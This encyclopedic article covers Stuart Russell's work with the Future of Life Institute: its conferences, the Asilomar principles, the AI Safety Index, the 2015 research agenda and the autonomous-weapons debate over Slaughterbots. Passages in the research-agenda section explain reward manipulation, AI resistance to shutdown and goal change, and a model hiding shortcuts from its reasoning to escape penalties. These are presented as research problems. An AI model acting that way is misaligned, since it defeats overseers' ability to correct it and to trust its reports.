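# Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute: AI safety research, autonomous weapons and Human Compatible

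## Russell's role at the institute and its two founding conferences

Stuart Russell (born 1962) is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a leading figure in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. He studied physics at Oxford and earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986 before joining the Berkeley faculty. He is best known in AI for *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google. More than 1,500 universities in 135 countries have used it. In 2016 he founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he still directs, and in 2019 he published *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers on how people might keep control of machines more capable than themselves. *Stuart Russell*, a profile from the University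 of Cambridge's Bennett School, lists the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures and fellowship of the Royal Society among his honours. The textbook is the most relevant of his achievements here because his warnings about how the field builds its machines concern methods he taught to a generation of its students.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that funds research and campaigns on extreme risks from technology, especially AI. Five people founded it in spring 2014: Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who chairs it; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who is now its president and chief executive; Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychology researcher. Volunteers ran it at first. It now has several dozen staff and is funded by an endowment that the programmer Vitalik Buterin created in 2021 with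 a gift of cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. According to FLI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, it takes no donations from AI companies.

Russell was close to this circle before FLI existed. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) lists him as an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that Tallinn co-founded. That spring he joined Tegmark and the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek in a public call for more research on the risks of AI, which the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) announced on 6 May. FLI held its launch event at MIT later that month, as CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) reported.

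Russell seems to have joined FLI's scientific advisory board at the start, since the institute's website listed him there in early May 2014, some weeks before the launch. By January 2015 FLI was using his name to introduce itself. Its announcement of a large donation, preserved in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, singled out two board members, Russell and the Italian computer scientist Francesca Rossi. Rossi had just joined, as Galef noted in *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015).

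Russell's advisory title gave him no visible power at FLI. FLI's current account says that its policy staff and board of directors decide its positions, and gives advisers no role. So an FLI campaign is not evidence of what Russell thinks, and his opinions do not commit FLI. The title also appears to have lapsed. An archived copy of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* from March 2022 lists him on a 14-member scientific advisory board, along with Rossi, Elon Musk and some actors. In September 2026, the institute's *Our people* page named five directors and the staff, but did not include an advisory board or Russell. Its *About us* page still mentions "external advisors" without naming them, so he may be one informally.

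### Puerto Rico, January 2015

FLI's first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the aim was to find research directions that would help people get the benefits of AI while avoiding the pitfalls. The organisers excluded the press so that guests could be candid, and promised that nobody's talks or statements would be shared without permission. They called this the Chatham House Rule, though that rule usually lets people repeat what they heard if they don't identify the speaker.

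The conference opened on the morning of 3 January with an overview talk on each of its four themes. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington spoke on law, Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT on economics, Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta on how and when human-level AI might arrive, and Russell on the long-term future of AI. Each theme then had a three-hour session of talks and panel discussion. The session closest in subject to Russell's talk, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", dealt with the idea that machines able to improve themselves might quickly surpass humans. Its listed speakers were the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman, Tallinn and Musk, but not Russell.

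He also sat on the 11-member scientific organising committee. Five members worked for Google or Microsoft: Norvig, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year before. The academics were Russell, Brynjolfsson, Rossi, Selman, Tegmark and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London. A separate group, mostly FLI people, handled local arrangements, and Tallinn, FLI and CSER supported the conference.

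The guest list was an unusual mixture for its time. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), which collects the participants' biographies, lists Thomas Dietterich, then president of AI's main scientific society, on the same page as Benja Fallenstein, who did mathematical research on "Friendly AI". Nicholas Hay, one of Russell's doctoral students, also attended and was interested in machines that learn to share human values. Russell, whose textbook was the standard one in the field, probably made the subject look more respectable to the mainstream researchers there, though nobody measured this. The meeting led to an open letter, a research-priorities document that Russell wrote with Daniel Dewey and Tegmark, and a grant programme funded by Musk.

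### Asilomar, January 2017

Two years later FLI brought a larger group to Asilomar, on the Californian coast, for a meeting called Beneficial AI 2017. It began with a workshop for FLI grant holders on 4 and 5 January, and the main conference followed, ending on the 8th. The scientific committee had shrunk to seven members, all of whom had served in 2015: Brynjolfsson, Horvitz, Norvig, Rossi, Russell, Selman and Tegmark. The three DeepMind founders and Shanahan were no longer on it.

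Russell was on the programme three times, going by the schedule that Conn published in *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017):

- On 4 January he spoke in the grantees' workshop, in a session on value learning, which means getting a machine to work out what people want. He then joined a panel on where that research should go next.
- On 6 January he gave one of the opening keynotes, in a session on progress since Puerto Rico. Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning pioneer from Montreal, spoke in the same session.
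- On 7 January he sat on a nine-person panel about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, alongside Musk, Hassabis, Bostrom and others. Tegmark moderated.

Russell gave the workshop talk as a grant winner, so by 2017 he was doing research with FLI's money as well as advising it and helping to plan its conferences. Such overlaps are common in a small field, and nothing suggests that this one was improper. But it does mean that Russell was not an outsider when he later praised or defended FLI's work.

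### Making the 23 principles

The best-known product of the Asilomar conference is a list of 23 short principles for the development of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how the organisers arrived at it. From existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, they compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology. They then looked for overlaps and simplified the list into a draft set of principles. Before the conference, they surveyed attendees for improvements and additions, and revised the draft heavily in response.

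At the conference, small breakout groups went through the principles and sent back detailed comments, which produced some new principles, better wordings and, in several cases, rival versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version. A principle made the final list only if at least 90% of the participants supported it.

That is a high bar, and wording that almost everyone in a mixed group can accept tends to leave the hard questions open. Principle 10, on value alignment (making an AI system's objectives match what people want), reads, "Highly autonomous AI systems should be designed so that their goals and behaviors can ..." It does not specify whose values count or what would serve as assurance. Principle 18 reads, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." These are weapons that select and attack human targets without a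 person deciding on each attack. The principle does not propose a ban on them or specify what any government or company should do.

The 90% who supported a principle did not necessarily agree on the reasons for it. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and accepted the one that warns against assuming upper limits on what AI will be able to do, but he told FLI that it bothered him because it seemed to hint that superhuman AI was close. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI than about a machine turning on people by itself. FLI had also invited the people counted in the 90%, so the figure does not measure the opinion of AI researchers in general. Wider support came later, through signatures. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) reports 5,720 of them, and an older tally on the same page includes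 1,200 AI and robotics researchers.

It is unclear how much of this was Russell's doing. He had spoken on value learning at the workshop, and value alignment became a principle. One of the signatories whom FLI quoted in support of it was Anca Dragan, his Berkeley colleague and a co-leader of his research centre. But FLI's account of the drafting uses "we" throughout, credits no principle to any individual and omits the versions that failed. Committee members also did not always get the wording they wanted. Rossi, who was on the committee, told FLI that she would have made the value-alignment principle more general, so that it also covered systems in which a person takes the final decision. The evidence shows at most that Russell helped to choose the agenda and argued for value alignment in front of the people who then voted on it, not that the principle was his.

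### Trust, enforcement and the AI Safety Index

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and a guest at the first conference, made one of the sharper criticisms of the Asilomar principles. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, he argued that they are too ambiguous to rely on trust alone, because people have competing values and disagree about what a healthy society is. Unless AI builders have to disclose what their systems are for and how they work, he wrote, the public must rely on "technology elites" to follow the principles and settle the ambiguities sensibly. He added that such trust has proved mistaken many times in history. He nonetheless welcomed the principle on autonomous weapons and had signed a 2015 letter with the same aim.

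The organisers wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that they hoped the list would be "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals", and they never presented it as a set of rules. FLI also argues that invitation-only meetings of experts from companies and universities improve coordination and common understanding. This answers part of the complaint, since people from rival laboratories probably do talk more freely without reporters in the room. It does not answer Hibbard's main point, because a better understanding among insiders gives outsiders no way to check what the insiders do.

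California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in August 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Our history*, but the endorsement did not bind developers. A second measure, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), would have backed them as "guiding values" but failed after it was referred to a judiciary committee.

FLI has since moved from asking companies to behave well to grading them. It first published its AI Safety Index in December 2024. Hardin wrote in *Major AI Companies Have 'Significant Gaps' in Safety Measures* (2024) that a panel of experts assessed six companies in six categories. Three more editions have followed, and Russell has had a part in all four. He was a panellist on the first, and AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects evidence about AI, preserves a comment he made in that role. When the second came out in July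 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review* quoted him on the results. He said that some companies were making token efforts, "but none are doing enough". He was a named reviewer for the third and fourth editions, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December 2025, and *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July 2026.

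For the 2026 edition, FLI gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a questionnaire, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven reviewers then graded each company from A to F in each domain and gave written reasons. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. No company scored above C- on existential safety, which covers keeping control of very powerful systems. The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds.

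That finding is relevant to Hibbard's argument. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, all spoke at Asilomar. The fifth principle from that meeting was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The meeting may have helped the three men understand one another, but it did not make their companies keep their promises nine years later. Russell said in the 2026 edition that companies had once committed to releasing new systems only with adequate safety measures, and that "now, they're planning to release them even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". In the same release, Tegmark said the companies "are sprinting toward a cliff".

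The grades need careful reading. FLI calls the panel independent, and Russell does not work for any of the companies, but FLI is a campaigning organisation that chooses the reviewers and assembles the evidence. AI for Less Suffering marks the first edition down slightly as a source for that reason. Russell also applies a demanding standard. In 2024 he complained that nothing the companies were doing "provides any kind of quantitative guarantee of safety", and he doubted that anyone could give such a guarantee for systems built as "giant black boxes". A reviewer who wants guarantees will find little to reward at any current AI company. Outsiders cannot tell how far this lowers the results, because FLI publishes the panel's average but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

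## The 2015 research-priorities document

In 2015, Russell and FLI's chair, Tegmark, co-wrote a paper about the guarantees that Russell found missing at the AI companies in 2024. The research-priorities document lists research topics that might help to make AI beneficial and "robust in the sense that the benefits are guaranteed". Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drafted the initial version. János Kramár and Richard Mallah gave major input, and guests from the Puerto Rico conference commented. The document does not show who wrote which passage, but two of its main ideas go back to Russell's earlier work. A cautionary example about a vacuum cleaner comes from his textbook, and the document cites papers of his from 1998 and 2000 for the idea that machines could learn values by observation.

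*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) is dated 23 January 2015. *AI Magazine* printed a revised version that December, which *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) reproduces. The structure and most of the wording stayed the same. The main changes are in the questions about weapons and in the conclusion, where the authors added a reply to critics.

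The open letter of January 2015 is easy to confuse with the document because FLI gave both the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The letter is a few paragraphs long, names no author and gives Tegmark as the contact. It recommends more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and refers readers to the attached document for examples. More than 8,000 people signed the letter, rather than the document's list of research topics. They included Hassabis, Bengio and two other pioneers of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

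### Four ways for a system to fail

The document has a short-term and a long-term half. The short-term half opens with economics and law, such as which jobs machines will take over first and who is liable when a driverless car crashes. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, the authors remark, their makers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. Then come four problems for computer scientists, each of which fits a question that an engineer might ask:

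- Verification: "Did I build the system right?" The task is to prove that a system has certain formal properties.
- Validity: "Did I build the right system?" A system can meet all its formal requirements and still do things that nobody wants.
- Security: "How can I prevent unauthorized access?" This wording comes from *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion to the document. The document itself defines the problem as stopping outsiders from deliberately manipulating a system.
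- Control: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" People need a way to step in once the system is running.

By 2015, engineers had mathematically verified seL4, the core of an operating system, against a formal specification, which gave a strong guarantee against crashes. Russell and colleagues hoped to do something similar for AI by building it from separate modules, proving properties of each one and combining the results. They acknowledged that a robot, unlike an ordinary program running on a machine its designer understands, works in surroundings the designer knows only in part. Letting the robot learn helps it cope but makes it harder to verify. The existing mathematical guarantees for learning systems applied mostly to unrealistically simple cases, and even then required impractical amounts of data.

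Industry instead turned to huge neural networks, which learn from data as a whole and do not divide neatly into modules that someone could check one at a time. Russell complained about these "giant black boxes" in 2024, and the leading AI systems of 2026 are of this kind. The document's section on verification mentions neural networks in only one clause, so it was a poor guide to the kind of system that would most need checking.

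The document's near-term proposals on control were more modest. It suggested studying how an automated car should hand the wheel back to its driver, and how to save human judgement for the decisions where it matters most.

### How a correct proof can allow a bad result

The document's clearest reasoning concerns what a proof can establish about an AI system. A verification theorem has the form "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." For a driverless car, φ might be the assumption that the painted lane markings match the road, and ψ the requirement that the car stay between them.

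Even if the theorem is true, the car can be dangerous in two ways. First, φ may be false and the car may break ψ as a result. If the paint has worn off, the car may wander out of its lane, and the proof doesn't rule this out because it covers only roads with good markings. Second, the car may satisfy ψ and still do harm. Sometimes this also happens because φ is false, as when roadworks have moved the lane and the car follows the old paint into a barrier. But ψ can also be the wrong requirement, because a car that must never leave its lane will not swerve around a fallen cyclist, even on a road with good markings.

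The vacuum cleaner example illustrates a wrong requirement ψ. The owner tells the vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container. The best way to meet the requirement is to repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and vacuum it up again. The owner should have asked for a clean floor instead.

No proof can rule out mistakes of this kind. Nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial", so nobody can prove that a system which satisfies ψ will be beneficial. Russell and colleagues acknowledge this, which weakens their talk of guaranteed benefits. Engineers could at most guarantee that a system meets the requirements people wrote down, in the conditions they assumed.

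In 2015 the vacuum cleaner was a textbook example, not a fault in a real product. Kumar (2016) pointed out in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* that a real Roomba has no goal and just carries out a procedure that its designers expect to work. The problem arises when a machine searches for whatever scores best, which is how developers now train many AI models. Suppose developers want a model to stop taking shortcuts, so they lower its score whenever its written reasoning mentions one. The model can raise its score by taking fewer shortcuts, or by taking just as many and leaving them out of its reasoning. Like the owner of the vacuum cleaner, the developers would have rewarded something other than what they wanted.

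### The long-term half

The second half of the document concerns AI that learns as broadly as people do and outperforms them at most mental tasks. Many researchers in 2015 thought such systems too remote to work on, but the document argues that a non-negligible probability of their arrival is enough to justify a small investment in research, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. It adds that experts have a poor record of ruling things out. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

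The insurance argument justifies spending small sums on research, and "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" claimed no more for it. The argument doesn't show how much to spend, and research, unlike insurance, may provide nothing even if the disaster happens. Nor does the argument depend on when advanced AI arrives. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that human-level AI was "decades away at least, according to most experts and surveys", but still wanted work to begin because the problems would take a long time to solve. AI has since advanced so quickly that the probability needs much less defending than it did then.

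Three of the long-term problems became central to AI safety. The first is reward manipulation. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying to earn a numerical reward, and the document predicted that very capable systems would try to manipulate the reward or take direct control of it. This goes further than the vacuum cleaner, which only exploits a badly chosen requirement. The document compared the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target.

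Another problem is how to give a machine the right values. Nobody can write down everything that people care about. The document says that even turning a country's laws into a formula would be beyond current methods, and would work badly anyway because legislators rely on people to apply the law flexibly. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent wants from what it does, might help, but people often fail to achieve what they want. Russell's Future of Life Institute grant proposal, *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, gives the example that people's failure to cure cancer does not show that they don't care about it. A machine therefore has to allow for human limits before it can learn much from human behaviour.

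The last of the three is shutdown. A system pursuing a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then finish the task. It has similar reasons to gather resources and to resist changes to its goals. The document called for research on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist correction, and suggested that designers might achieve this through the way a system values outcomes. It also proposed "containers" to hold systems whose values or controllability remained in doubt.

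### Questions about weapons, but no ban

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" raises questions about lethal autonomous weapons but does not call for a ban, although Russell later became a prominent opponent of such weapons. It asks whether they can comply with humanitarian law, and whether they would make leaders more willing to fight or set off accidental battles. It also asks whether a ban could define autonomy precisely enough and be enforced, and how the weapons should fit into the chain of command if they are legal. Another question is how to define "meaningful human control", the contested requirement that a person keep real authority over a system's actions. Elsewhere, the paper says only that such control "may be desirable" for weapons.

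The questions about autonomous weapons became more pointed between the January and December versions; a separate open letter on the weapons came out in July. The January version included the question of how responsibility for these weapons should "be distributed". The December version includes the questions of how to keep responsibility with "specific human actors" and whether the weapons would become "the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists". Even so, researchers who thought the weapons lawful could have worked on the same questions as those who wanted to outlaw them.

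### Musk's $10 million and Russell's grant

On 15 January 2015 Musk, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference, donated $10 million to FLI for a research programme. Applications opened a week later. FLI received about 300, requesting about $100 million in total, and invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals (Future of Life Institute, 2015). On 1 July it announced 37 winning teams and planned to give them about $7 million, according to Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015). Musk's money would not cover all the good proposals, so Open Philanthropy, a funder created by GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, added $1,186,000. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives the total as $6.5 million. FLI does not explain the difference there, but it reviewed multi-year grants annually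 and could reduce them.

Russell's project, "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning", was recommended for $342,727, about 5% of the planned total. He was on FLI's scientific advisory board at the time, and FLI had told applicants it wanted the sort of research described in the document he had helped write. Others also had overlapping roles. Rossi was both an adviser and a grant winner, and Dewey helped FLI run the competition before going to work for Open Philanthropy.

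The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had some safeguards. *An International Request for Proposals* promised confidential review by outside experts, followed by a ranking from an expert panel. Keeping the outside reviewers' names secret is normal in science, but it prevents others from checking their ties to applicants. The document also gave no rule on applications from FLI's own advisers. Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended the final panel meeting, thought the recommendations consistently reflected the quality of the proposals. However, it was a co-funder and so not a neutral judge, and it also heard that some applicants were concerned about who was on the panel. Russell was a strong candidate on merit, having helped to invent inverse reinforcement learning, and there is no evidence that he influenced the decision. FLI can fairly be criticized for not saying publicly how it handled applications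 from its advisers.

Under the grant, Russell's group soon published a model in which a robot must serve a person without knowing at first what the person wants, an early form of the assistance games in *Human Compatible*. He also taught a graduate course on the subject to about 20 doctoral students. The programme as a whole is harder to judge. After a year and a half, Open Philanthropy reported FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, but had grown more worried that some researchers were relabelling work they would have done anyway. FLI had warned applicants against this, calling it "fishing for money". The letter may also have affected government funding. An official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of it, and Russell then argued for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals.

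### The "anti-AI" charge and the breadth of the letter

By December 2015 some people had called the research agenda and the concerns behind it "anti-AI". The authors, who do not name these critics, wrote that they "vigorously contest this characterization". They argued that AI would affect society more as it grew more powerful, and that AI researchers had a duty to make that effect a good one. The document supports their defense, since it does not propose slowing AI research and expresses hope that AI could help end disease and poverty. A critic could still have worried about the effects of drawing attention to these concerns. Open Philanthropy saw some risk that work in the field would encourage counterproductive regulation, though it expected its grant to reduce that risk on balance.

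The signatories agreed on less than their number suggests. The letter does not use the word "safety" or mention superintelligence, human extinction or weapons, although Musk explained his donation by saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". A person could sign it because they feared for humanity's survival or because they wanted more reliable software. The signatories included Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was studying how to keep superintelligent machines aligned with human interests, and Dan Weld, whose main worries were job losses and terrorism.

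The letter showed that many leading researchers would publicly support research on making AI robust and beneficial, which mattered in a field that had mostly left others to decide what its systems were for. It did not settle how worried those researchers were. In 2016 Russell co-wrote a rebuttal to an *MIT Technology Review* article claiming that real AI scientists were not worried about an existential threat. The rebuttal again brought up Rutherford's "moonshine" remark.

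## The case for banning autonomous weapons and the dispute over Slaughterbots

Russell's campaign against autonomous weapons began before FLI existed. In February 2013 Human Rights Watch, which investigates atrocities, asked him to support a campaign against "killer robots". The request puzzled him, and he suggested starting with a professional rule that computer scientists should not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans. Russell (2022) describes this in an essay on what he learned from eight years of arms-control diplomacy.

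Early campaigners worried mostly that the weapons would hit the wrong people, such as a child with a toy gun. Russell came to think this emphasis was a strategic mistake, because better software should make such errors rarer and the argument would then count in favour of the weapons. His own argument applies even to weapons that never misidentify anyone.

### The argument from scale

A drone pilot can carry out only so many attacks in a day, so an army that relies on pilots needs more of them to attack more people. Autonomy removes this limit. Someone still has to launch the weapons, but nobody has to find each target or approve each attack, so the number of attacks depends only on how many weapons the attacker owns. In an interview with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Crowder, 2017), Russell compared this to Google, which serves a billion customers without a billion employees because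 its software repeats the same steps for each one. To serve more, he said, "you just buy more hardware."

A weapon without a crew can also be very small. Russell imagines a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive. A Swiss government drone centre tested a charge of that weight on a model head in 2018 and concluded that a victim would be unlikely to survive. Factories might eventually make such weapons very cheaply, and a shipping container could hold a million of them. Russell calls this part of the scenario speculative.

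The weapons would not need to be reliable either. Russell thinks one that works 80% of the time is good enough for an army, which can send three instead of one. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But a jammer or a steel net that stops one drone may well stop the other two, so this figure applies only where the victims have no good defence.

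An attacker could also choose the victims. Russell's example is a swarm that kills every male aged 12 to 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic group, and leaves the buildings intact. The attacker could raise the death toll gradually from ten to a hundred thousand, whereas the first use of a nuclear weapon would cross an obvious threshold. For these reasons he classes small anti-personnel weapons of this kind as weapons of mass destruction.

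Russell aimed the argument at governments' self-interest, because he doubted that moral appeals alone would move them. He cited the precedent of Richard Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons in 1969, which Nixon made after becoming convinced that they would reduce American security. In 2015 Russell made his case to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty forum in Geneva that discusses autonomous weapons and decides by consensus. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked it, but the Americans and British did not. Russell suspects that they wanted to keep their military lead.

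### What Russell would ban

Russell accepts the use of military AI in intelligence analysis, logistics and the detection of surprise attacks. He would also exempt from a ban missile defences, which are autonomous but aim at missiles, and drones that people pilot remotely.

Russell's model for a ban is the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chemical weapons are low-tech, and anyone can find recipes for them online, but the treaty has kept countries from mass-producing them, partly by requiring a company that receives an order for 500 tons of a precursor chemical to find out who the customer is. Russell would put similar duties on drone makers. He concedes that terrorists could still build a few autonomous weapons, but thinks they would have little reason to, since someone with only a few dozen drones could have people pilot them instead.

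Russell has also considered a partial ban. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, where they discussed setting a minimum weight and explosive payload. These limits would outlaw small anti-personnel drones but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had set a precedent by banning exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Russell thought such a deal better than nothing but far from ideal, because it would mean conceding that machines may decide whom to kill, and manufacturers would keep pressing against the size limit.

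The argument from scale supports the partial ban better than the total one. Submarines are too large to pack by the million into a shipping container, and Russell himself told the *Bulletin* that the danger of mass destruction "doesn't apply so much" to submarine warfare or aerial combat. Banning those weapons too requires another argument, either a moral one or the practical one that a simple rule is easier to defend.

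### The 2015 letter and the case for the weapons

In July 2015 Russell and other researchers launched an open letter, released by FLI. Its central demand was "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", as quoted in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* reported that the letter had nearly 14,000 signatures the week it was presented at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Russell later put the total at 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people.

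The journalist Evan Ackerman replied in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that nobody could stop these weapons from coming. He thought the better question was whether armed robots might cause fewer casualties than armed humans. *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) makes a more careful version of this argument, in which a state may use an autonomous weapon only where the weapon can comply with the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers. Autonomous weapons may take decades to meet that standard in dense cities, or may never meet it, but they could meet it soon at sea and in the air.

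This is a good answer to people who object only to targeting errors. Russell replies that it assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they now use piloted drones. If more parties use them, more often and against different targets, civilian deaths could rise even as accuracy improves. And a legal test would not deter a government or militia that wants to kill civilians. The two positions are partly compatible, since a treaty could ban cheap anti-personnel swarms and still allow a ship to defend itself.

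### Making Slaughterbots

By 2017 Russell thought that neither the public nor the people in power understood what he was warning about. A senior US defence official had seriously told him that there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films. Russell had never been worried about that, so he wrote a one-page treatment for a short film.

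Not much of the treatment survived. The production company, Space Digital, developed the script and had the idea of opening with a chief executive's sales pitch. FLI funded the film once they had roughly agreed on a script. All the drones are computer-generated, including the one in the executive's hand.

The film lasts just under eight minutes. The head of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces, evades capture and blasts open a mannequin's skull. He declares nuclear weapons obsolete and says that a $25 million order of drones could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder members of the US Congress and student activists, whom they identified through social media. In a closing appeal, Russell says that the film "shows the results of integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have" and that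 allowing machines to choose to kill people would be devastating.

Russell presented the film in Geneva on 13 November 2017, at an event that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots held during a CCW meeting. *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017) reported that more than 70 countries were taking part in the meeting, chaired by India's ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill. The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, saying such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Many of Russell's AI colleagues made the opposite mistake of thinking the film's sales pitch was real.

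The film had hundreds of thousands of views on YouTube by 5 December 2017 and more than 2 million by 22 December, when the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attacked it in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'*. An undated War on the Rocks article, *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones*, gives a later figure of more than 3 million. A sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, came out on 30 November 2021 with new scenarios of attacks on civilians and passed 2 million views in about a week.

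### Scharre's critique, and what the wars since then show

Paul Scharre, who wrote the CNAS piece, had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. He thought the film worked well as propaganda but failed "miserably" as an argument. He accepted that the technology existed but disputed four assumptions, which he called "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes them in full: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

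Russell replied to Scharre in *IEEE Spectrum* on 23 January 2018 with Aguirre, Tegmark and Ariel Conn, who then worked for FLI. They argued that autonomous weapons could plausibly become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They called Scharre's claim that a ban would not work "inconsistent with the historical record", and the idea that an unregulated arms race would make people safer "at best, wishful thinking". Scharre responded in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (CNAS, 2018), where he attributed much of the disagreement to politics and to how institutions react to technology.

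Scharre was right about what mass-produced drones would be used for, but underestimated how many would be made. *Drones* (2024), a long blog post that collects press reports on the war in Ukraine, quotes President Zelenskyy's figure of 1.5 million drones made in Ukraine in the first months of 2024, with capacity for more than 4 million a year. The small ones cost from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. But Ukraine and Russia built them to hit soldiers, vehicles and equipment, usually one at a time and with a pilot. *Drones* concludes that the war "has not yet produced 'slaughterbots'" but has taken giant steps towards them.

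The most technical dispute was about defences against small drones. Scharre wrote that the US government was working on ways to "shoot down, jam, fry, hack, ensnare" them, and that even chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. Russell had told the *Bulletin* a few weeks earlier that he knew of no effective defence. He said a naval laser could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, designers could harden drones against electromagnetic pulses, and defenders who wanted to use their own swarms would have to station them almost everywhere in advance.

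Jamming worked well against piloted drones in Ukraine. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that most units were hitting their targets only 30% to 50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%, mainly because of jamming. Both armies responded by using some drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't affect, and others that use software to steer themselves over the last stretch. *The Economist* reported hit rates above 80% for AI-guided drones, though jamming could still defeat them before they got close enough to recognise a target. Scharre was right that people under attack are not helpless, but jamming, the defence that worked best, also gave both sides a strong reason to make drones more autonomous.

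None of this quite tests the film's scenario. Ukraine has shot down large, slow drones with machine guns on pickup trucks, and even from a 1970s propeller plane, but the film's drones are palm-sized and attack students in a lecture hall who have no warning and no nets. After Ukraine attacked Russian air bases in 2025 with drones it had smuggled close to them, Schneier (2025), in *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack*, called for more research on disabling drones remotely and automatically, which suggests that the problem was still unsolved.

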